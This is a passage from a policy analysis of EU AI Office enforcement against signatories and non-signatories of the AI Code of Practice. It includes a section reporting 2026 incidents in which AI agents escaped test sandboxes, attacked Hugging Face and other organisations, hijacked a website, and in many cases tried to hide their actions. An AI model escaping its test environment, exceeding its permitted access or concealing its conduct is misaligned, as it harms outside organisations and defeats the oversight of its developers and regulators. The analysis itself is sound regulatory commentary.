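Few real non-signatories will resemble Bexcombe. Some companies presumably refuse to sign because they do not want to take the measures in the Code, so a refusal is some evidence that a company's measures differ from the Code's. The Office can fairly use that evidence to decide which companies to question first. Once a company answers, the Office has direct evidence about its measures, and the refusal adds very little.

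### Meta's refusal and the voluntariness objection

Meta announced that it would not sign the Code on 18 July 2025, the day the Commission published the Guidelines. In the company's statement, which the French law firm UGGC Avocats reproduces, Joel Kaplan objected that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He added that this over-reach would throttle the development and use of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. He did not mention information requests or evaluation access.

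The complaint about uncertainty is the weaker of the two. A company that rejects the Code has to find out for itself what the Office will accept, so refusing probably leaves Meta less certain of its duties under the Act. Kaplan may have meant that the Code's commitments are vague and that the Commission could later hold a signatory to a strict reading of them. That is a fair worry, given how closely the Commission has since interpreted the measure on risk responsibilities, but he did not say which commitments he meant.

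He had a better case on scope. The National Law Review also found that the Code "introduces several elements that go beyond the Regulation". For example, the Act does not mention a five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach or free model access for independent evaluators after release. Paul, Weiss quotes the Code's drafters as saying that it helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". These positions are compatible because the Code contains requirements that the Act does not specify, but they apply only to companies that agree to them.

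Kaplan also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act. According to Verdict, the chief executives of companies such as Airbus and BNP Paribas had called for a pause. The letter shows that many businesses besides Meta were uneasy about the Act, but it is poor evidence against the Code in particular. Airbus and BNP Paribas are better known as users of AI than as providers of general-purpose models. Mistral AI, which is a provider, backed the letter and then signed the Code. However, when the Code came out, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that industry groups had criticised the Code itself as too restrictive.

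A more general objection, which applies to any company that doesn't sign, is that the Code is voluntary in name only if refusing brings more questions, each with a possible fine for a careless answer. The members of the European Parliament who monitor the Act have added to the pressure by calling on all providers to sign. They described signing as a demonstration of good faith and commitment to European values, which implies criticism of companies that decline (CADE Project's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*).

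Lawyers have sometimes overstated the pressure to sign. UGGC Avocats told clients that signatories should benefit from a "presumption of compliance" and that others would face "stricter controls". Latham & Watkins wrote that endorsement had given the Code "general validity". The Code has neither effect, so a board that relied on this advice might sign to obtain a protection that does not exist.

The Commission's best reply is that Articles 53 and 55 bind every provider and that only the method of proof differs. Without the Code, the Office would have to question every provider in full about its documentation, copyright policy and risk management. On this view, signing spares a provider some of those questions, and a provider that refuses to sign is treated no worse than if the Code did not exist.

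That reply holds so long as the Office asks a non-signatory only what it would have asked without the Code.

The reply fails if the Office treats the Code itself as the standard. If the Office regarded four separate risk responsibilities as the minimum that Article 55 allows, the Code would bind Larkfield even though Larkfield had not signed it, and Kaplan's complaint about scope would be justified. How the Office uses the answers matters more here than how many questions it asks.

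Some supporters of the unequal treatment value it because it pushes companies to sign. Christoph argues that if the Office visibly enforces the asymmetry, it will create a "tangible incentive" for more providers to join, and that Meta would have to choose between signing the Code and facing heavier scrutiny. This prediction is plausible, but the Commission could not safely use it as a reason for the unequal treatment, because the EU courts can annul a measure whose main purpose was not the one the institution stated. A request that helps the Office check a copyright policy is lawful even if it also makes signing more attractive, but it would be unlawful for the Office to send a request in order to recruit a signatory.

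### Are signatories watched too lightly?

Other critics have the opposite worry. IAPP reported that civil society groups found the Code too deferential to industry, and that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators on the Act, wanted robust oversight. The Parliament's monitoring group warned that adherence must not be merely symbolic. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's praise for the Code probably did not reassure them. Verdict quotes her as saying, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the code is aligned with their needs."

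Barry Scannell and Leo Moore of William Fry saw a "two-tier system" in the Commission's early leniency, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI guide 'leaves key questions unresolved'*. They argued that signatories were safe from regulatory scrutiny until August 2026 even if they did not comply, and that non-signatories did not have this protection. This overstates the difference, since the Commission could not use its enforcement powers against anyone before then. Their point has more force now that it can. There would be two tiers if the AI Office still excused a signatory's failings as good-faith delays but questioned a non-signatory about the same failings.

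The critics' best argument is that if the Office concentrates on the companies it knows least about, it may spend its time on minor models and take the reports on major ones on trust. Most of the well-known Western developers of the most capable models have signed. Suppose the Office thinks there is a 5% chance that a signatory's report hides a serious flaw in a model with 100 million users, and a 40% chance that a non-signatory's model with one million users has such a flaw. The expected number of users exposed is 5 million in the first case and 400,000 in the second, so the Office should look at the signatory first, even though it knows much more about that company.

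Limited staffing makes this choice harder to avoid. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Commission can reply that it has promised signatories a particular focus, not less scrutiny. Properly checking adherence to the Safety and Security chapter is demanding, and signatories give the Office plenty of material to check. The argument from missing information also applies to signatories. If a signatory's report is late or vague, or if an incident contradicts it, the Office lacks information it needs and should ask for it. This is a good reply, but it depends on officials reading the reports and comparing them with other evidence.

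### Equal treatment and proportionality

Under the EU principle of equal treatment, an institution must not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without an objective justification. The Court of Justice applied the principle in *Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine* (2008). A steel company complained that the EU's emissions trading scheme covered steel but not the competing plastics and aluminium industries. The Court found the industries comparable because they all emitted greenhouse gases. It still accepted the difference in treatment, partly because the chemical industry had so many installations that including it from the start would have made the new scheme much harder to run.

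The case partly supports the Commission because it suggests that administrative practicality can justify a difference in treatment, at least while a system is new. But the Court was reviewing a choice by the legislature, which has wide discretion. The Commission is applying a law that gives all providers of the same kind of model the same duties, so a court would probably want the Commission to give a more specific reason.

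Whether two providers are comparable depends on the purpose of the request. If the purpose is to fill a gap in the Office's knowledge, the documents the Office already holds on each provider matter more than whether the provider signed the code.

| Companies compared | What the Office has | May it ask the non-signatory for more? |
|---|---|---|
| A signatory with a systemic-risk model, and Larkfield before it reports anything | A full Model Report from the first, nothing comparable from Larkfield | Yes, because the situations differ |
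| Aldmoor and Bexcombe | The same documents from each | Only about later changes |
| A small signatory and a small non-signatory, neither of which has sent any documents | A promise from the first, nothing from the second | A little, to learn which measures the second company follows |
| A small signatory and the Swiss developers of Apertus | A promise from the first, public code and data from the second | Hardly, and on training data it may need to ask less |

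Proportionality also requires that a measure be suitable for its aim, that it be the least onerous of the suitable options, and that its disadvantages not be out of proportion to the aim. Information requests are clearly suitable. The second condition matters more in practice, because it means the Office should read what a company has already published or sent before drafting a questionnaire. The Commission similarly promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" in the Guidelines, as PPC Land reported. EU courts expect an institution to follow its own published rules of conduct or explain why it has not, so a non-signatory could rely on that promise even though the Guidelines do not bind providers.

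A non-signatory would find it hard in practice to win an equal treatment argument. Bexcombe would need to know what the Office had asked Aldmoor to show that the Office had treated Aldmoor better, and the Office does not routinely publish its requests. Bexcombe also could not demand the same leniency if the Office had unlawfully overlooked a breach by Aldmoor, because EU law does not let a company rely on an illegality committed in another's favour. Proportionality is the more useful argument because Bexcombe can make it from its own file.

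### X and the disinformation code

A large company has already left a voluntary EU code shortly before binding rules took effect. In May 2023 X, then called Twitter, withdrew from the EU's code of practice on disinformation. Thierry Breton, the responsible commissioner, said the company could run but could not hide, because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, would soon apply to it. The Act's duties for the largest platforms took effect that August. In October the Commission sent X a formal request for information, and in December it opened proceedings against it. The Commission fined X €120 million two years later.

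The evidence does not show that the Commission was punishing X for leaving the code, though it may look that way. A week after its request to X, the Commission sent requests to Meta and TikTok, which were still signatories. It later opened proceedings against those companies too, as Christoph notes. The fine concerned X's paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, all of which the Digital Services Act regulates directly. The Commission may have started with X because it had left the code, or because it had cut back its moderation and changed the meaning of its checkmarks. The sequence of events is consistent with either explanation.

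A difference between the Digital Services Act and the AI Act also helps companies such as Meta. Recital 104 of the Digital Services Act allows the Commission to take an unexplained refusal to join a code into account when it decides whether a platform has broken the law. Despite this precedent, the legislature included no equivalent passage for general-purpose models in the AI Act, which is a further reason for the Commission to base its requests on missing information alone.

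### Voluntary testing in the United States

In the United States, AI developers have no general federal duty to accept government testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Fox Business, *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*). Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. By late June Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to testing, and the administration was pressing it to do so (Stanciuc 2026, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*).

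Meta's position has shifted somewhat since then. In June President Trump ordered a programme in which companies could voluntarily give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release (WCBI's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). In August Meta attended a White House meeting on the tests. The participants agreed that developers of advanced closed models would provide access 30 days before release, while openly released models would be exempt (Kommersant's *Белый дом договорился с IT-гигантами о проверках ИИ-моделей*, citing The Wall Street Journal). Meta does not appear to have announced its own testing agreement with CAISI.

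The voluntariness objection is stronger in this case than in Europe. No general federal law required Meta to show the government that its models were safe, so any obligation came from the pressure itself. A non-signatory in the EU already has legal duties, and the Office's questions help establish whether it meets them. However, American officials could not fine Meta for refusing, while the Commission can fine a company that ignores a request.

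In September Mark Zuckerberg signed a separate White House accord, under which companies are to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and have a board committee review the findings (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The accord has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). Zuckerberg reportedly drafted it himself. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*).

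Both of those companies have signed the EU's Code, and Microsoft has also agreed to let CAISI test its models. An official who judged companies by whether they had signed the White House accord would have been more suspicious of Microsoft than of Meta, without learning anything about how either tests its models.

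## Whether non-signatories have been questioned more in practice

Between 2 August and 5 December 2026, the Commission sent formal requests to both signatories and non-signatories. It has not published a list of recipients, so outsiders cannot tell which group received more. The AI Office seems to have chosen most recipients because it had few documents from them or little contact with them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies known to have faced the most questions, have both signed the Code.

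### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on Monday 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler gives that date, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*, a law firm's monthly summary. The law-firm article on Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late, because a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Virkkunen wrote about the Commission's enforcement on LinkedIn on the weekend of Saturday 29 August (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*), which may explain the later date.

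One set of requests went to developers of advanced models. Virkkunen discussed it in an interview with the EU-affairs news site Euractiv, summarised in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Office asked how developers protect their models and the physical infrastructure behind them, including against theft by other AI systems. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, how they follow up on the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor model use after release.

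The other set concerned copyright and training data. According to the article on Mondaq, it went to companies that had not published the training summary required by Article 53 and had not taken part in the Office's informal compliance dialogues. The Office asked them to provide the summary and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

Sources differ on which requests went to "more than 30" companies. Mondaq and Nemko Digital apply the figure only to the copyright requests. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told journalists that more than 30 companies had received requests in two main areas (TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*), which sounds like a combined total for copyright and security. The Commission has not said how many developers received the security questions.

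### How the Office chose the recipients

Neither of the two reported criteria for the copyright set mentions the Code, and a signatory could have met both. The researchers at Trinity College Dublin listed 46 signatories' models that they thought lacked a summary. A non-signatory that had already published a summary, as MiniMax had by early August, fell outside the set.

Most recipients had probably not signed. The Commission's September list had 21 full signatories, plus xAI. Even if all 22 received a request, at least nine other recipients had not signed. The actual number of non-signatories is likely much higher, because several of the best-known signatories were already in regular contact with the Office.

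That contact mattered because the Office prefers informal dialogue to formal requests. According to the European Commission, the Office had held compliance dialogues with providers about systemic risks since 2025 and expected to intensify them after August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the August requests left out some developers because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them in recent months.

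These explanations follow the reasoning of paragraph 95 but do not depend on whether a company has signed the code. In August, the Office apparently looked directly for gaps in its understanding by checking which companies had published a summary and which had talked to it.

However, the effect of dialogue is hard to separate from the effect of signing. Signatories have more regular contact with the Office through the taskforce and their reports, so a developer that received no request because of close dialogue was more likely to be a signatory, even if no official checked who had signed. A case of a non-signatory avoiding a request by talking openly to the Office, or of a signatory receiving one because it had not done so, would help separate the two, but none has become public.

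If the Office decides which providers to question based on their dialogue with it, Larkfield can reduce the number of requests it receives by agreeing to regular calls with officials and publishing its training summary. Neither step will help much if the Office bases that decision on whether a provider has signed the code.

Incidents only partly explain the August requests. The security questions came after a summer in which several companies' models attacked outside organisations, and press reports linked the questions to those attacks. But the questions concerned duties that apply to every provider of a systemic-risk model, so the Office could have asked them without any incident. The copyright requests were unrelated to the attacks.

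### What the missing names conceal

According to TecnoAndroid, Regnier justified withholding the names by saying that these were simple requests for information and that the dialogue with all the companies continued. This is a fair reason to avoid publicity, since readers could mistake a routine question for an accusation. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received a request, and none had answered by the time it published.

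Without the names, nobody can calculate the rate at which the Office questions each group. The Commission has not published a count of providers either. Suppose 25 of 31 recipients had not signed and six had. Those six would be 27% of the 22 full and partial signatories. If 60 non-signatories offered general-purpose models in the Union, the Office would have questioned 42% of them, which would fit the Guidelines' warning. If 150 did, the Office would have questioned 17% of them, and signatories would have been more likely to receive a request.

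A full list of the companies that received requests would not be enough to show whether non-signatories have been questioned more. Paragraph 95 refers to a larger number of requests throughout a model's lifecycle, so a proper test would count the requests each company received over several years. It would also have to count the questions in each request, because one request may contain two and another ninety.

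Christoph expected visible differences in treatment to give providers an incentive to sign. The secrecy also weakens that incentive, because a board deciding today whether to sign cannot see whether its competitors receive fewer requests after signing.

In an interview that dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October, Virkkunen said that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information and that several Chinese companies, which she did not name, had also received binding requests. No major Chinese developer has signed the Code, so the known recipients almost certainly include non-signatories as well as signatories.

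### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's most serious incident began on 9 July, while the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to Hardwareluxx, an agent used an unknown flaw in a proxy server to reach the open internet. The agent then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to find the solution to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. In late August, separate reports by OpenAI and independent investigators revealed that about 700 agents had taken part and that many had tried to hide what they had done (Reuters, on Euronext's website).

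After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The models were supposed to be working in a simulated environment, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had given them real internet access. The models used fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, according to KultureGeek.

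Officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about these incidents before they became public (Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026)). One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". By 7 September, OpenAI had also sent a report about a German website that its agents had hijacked in the spring and turned into a bulletin board for other agents. Regnier responded that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and have to be precise about the measures a company plans to take (Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*).

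The two signatories had therefore reported incidents, as the Act and the Code require, but the reports did not satisfy the Office. In November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Office had received incident reports but still lacked an overall picture (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She said this was because companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing and because the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

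Some incidents also happen outside the developer's own tests. In late July, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents it was testing, in 10 of 122 runs. Wright reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A regulator that relied only on developers' accounts of their own tests could miss such incidents.

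### From briefings to formal questions

| Date in 2026 | Step | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| July | Private briefings to the Commission about the incidents | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| 24 August | First formal requests | More than 30, unnamed |
| 9 October | Press reports Virkkunen's confirmation of requests | OpenAI, Anthropic, several Chinese companies |
| 6 November | Further questions, specifically about incidents | OpenAI, Anthropic |
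| 24 November | Commission receives replies | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| 4 December | Press reports a plan for formal proceedings | OpenAI, Anthropic |

It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients on 24 August. Regnier would not say at the time, but he stressed that the Commission had been in contact with both very recently. On 14 October, Virkkunen told a conference in Dublin that the Office had asked them about safety measures, independent evaluation and monitoring, after concluding that the companies' own publications did not explain the incidents well enough (VietnamPlus' *OpenAI và Anthropic phải giải trình về sự cố an ninh mạng*). Bloomberg also dates the Commission's approach to October. On this account, the Office may have left the two companies out in August because it was already talking to them, and sent formal questions when the talks proved insufficient.

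There is also evidence that they were in the August group. The subjects Virkkunen listed in Dublin match those in the August questions to advanced developers, and dpa presented her remarks as the first disclosure of names from the group of more than 30. If the Office left them out at first, their close contact with it delayed a formal request by less than seven weeks.

The scientific panel's role in the requests is also uncertain. Punto Informatico attributes them to the panel's advice, but dpa reported them on 9 October, the day the panel met, so the Office had very probably sent them before that meeting. The panel could have advised the Office earlier, since it had held its first meeting by the end of July.

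The questions of 6 November were narrower. According to ECO, the Office asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models had caused them. KultureGeek reports that it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since then. The replies arrived 18 days later. The requests became more specific as the Office learned more, as one would expect from the case law on necessity.

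The November questions also show that missing information can lead the Office to question a signatory. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised in the Code to report serious incidents within fixed deadlines. When the Office read in the press about cases it had not heard about from the companies, it had a strong reason to question them. It would have had the same reason to question a non-signatory with the same incidents.

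### Meta as a comparison

Meta is the most informative comparison because it has not signed the Code and its models were also involved in a hacking incident, as Borak notes. Virkkunen mentioned Meta and Google DeepMind alongside OpenAI and Anthropic when she addressed the scientific panel in October. If the Office had applied the Guidelines' warning automatically, Meta should have been among the first companies to receive detailed questions about its incident.

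There is no public report that the Office questioned Meta. Press accounts of the November questions name only OpenAI and Anthropic, although Virkkunen acknowledged that other companies had also had incidents. Meta may have received a confidential request, or it may have given the Office a full account without one. The Office may also have considered Meta's incident less serious than an attack by 700 agents. The press accounts also don't mention Google, which has signed the code, so the severity of the incidents explains the Office's choice better than whether a company signed.

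The Commission is planning formal proceedings, according to Bloomberg, but had not opened them as of 5 December, Newsit reported. If it goes ahead, its first known proceedings against model providers will concern two signatories, which also suggests that non-signatories have not faced more scrutiny. The proceedings would likely lead to a dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing.

This would show that signing the Code does not protect a company from investigation. It would be weak evidence that the Commission treats signatories more harshly, because OpenAI and Anthropic develop some of the most capable models and disclosed some of the most serious incidents.

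### Has the Commission tested any model?

There is no public sign that the Commission has ordered an evaluation under Article 92 of any company's model, whether or not the company signed the code. A Commission spokesperson said in December that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information. The Commission has made no similar statement about other companies, and it doesn't have to announce evaluations.

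The best-documented efforts to obtain access concerned signatories and took place before the powers applied. In late May, after OpenAI offered access to its cybersecurity model, Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco to learn more about Mythos and ask the company to make it available to the EU (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)). Regnier warned that from August the Commission would ensure it received access "if needed" (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Anthropic also offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

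Officials were interested in these models because of what they could do. The Commission pressed Anthropic for access to a model with unusual cybersecurity abilities even though the company had signed the Code. This supports the view that the Guidelines' warning fits document requests much better than access requests.

The lack of evaluations may also reflect the Commission's limited technical capacity. In September, it was still building its own secure test environments for advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise). The Commission would have had difficulty asking for a model's weights before it had somewhere safe to examine them, though it could have tested a model through an API or on the provider's servers.

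### Staff and outside experts

The AI Office had more than 140 employees before its powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most people in that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). On 31 July, the EU announced that the Office would gain another 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*).

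If all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people. That is fewer than the 100 that the chairs of the Code's Safety and Security chapter supported. It is also about half of Pour Demain's figure for 2030, though that figure covers more than the safety unit's work. The July amendments also increased the Office's workload by making it responsible for many AI systems as well as models.

The 38 posts work out to about one per company that received a request in August. The same officials may also have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and handle complaints. With so few people, the Office has good reason to prefer a conversation to a formal request when a company is willing to talk.

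Outside experts can fill some of the gaps. In July, the European Commission appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford who works on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems, as the Office's lead scientific adviser. His role includes supporting model testing and evaluation. Members of the scientific panel could also carry out tests. But Christoph thinks independent evaluators who can assess the most advanced models are even scarcer than the Office's own staff. The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluator for any Article 92 case.

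Limited capacity may affect signatories and non-signatories differently. An official can quickly check whether a company has published a training summary, and the Office can send the same letter to 30 companies that have not. The Office needs specialists to investigate how hundreds of agents escaped from a test, so it can run only a few such inquiries at once.

Some civil society groups want the Office to concentrate on the second kind of inquiry. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, said the Commission should focus on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Most of the well-known Western providers of such models have signed the code, so signatories could then face the hardest questions while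 non-signatories receive most of the letters.
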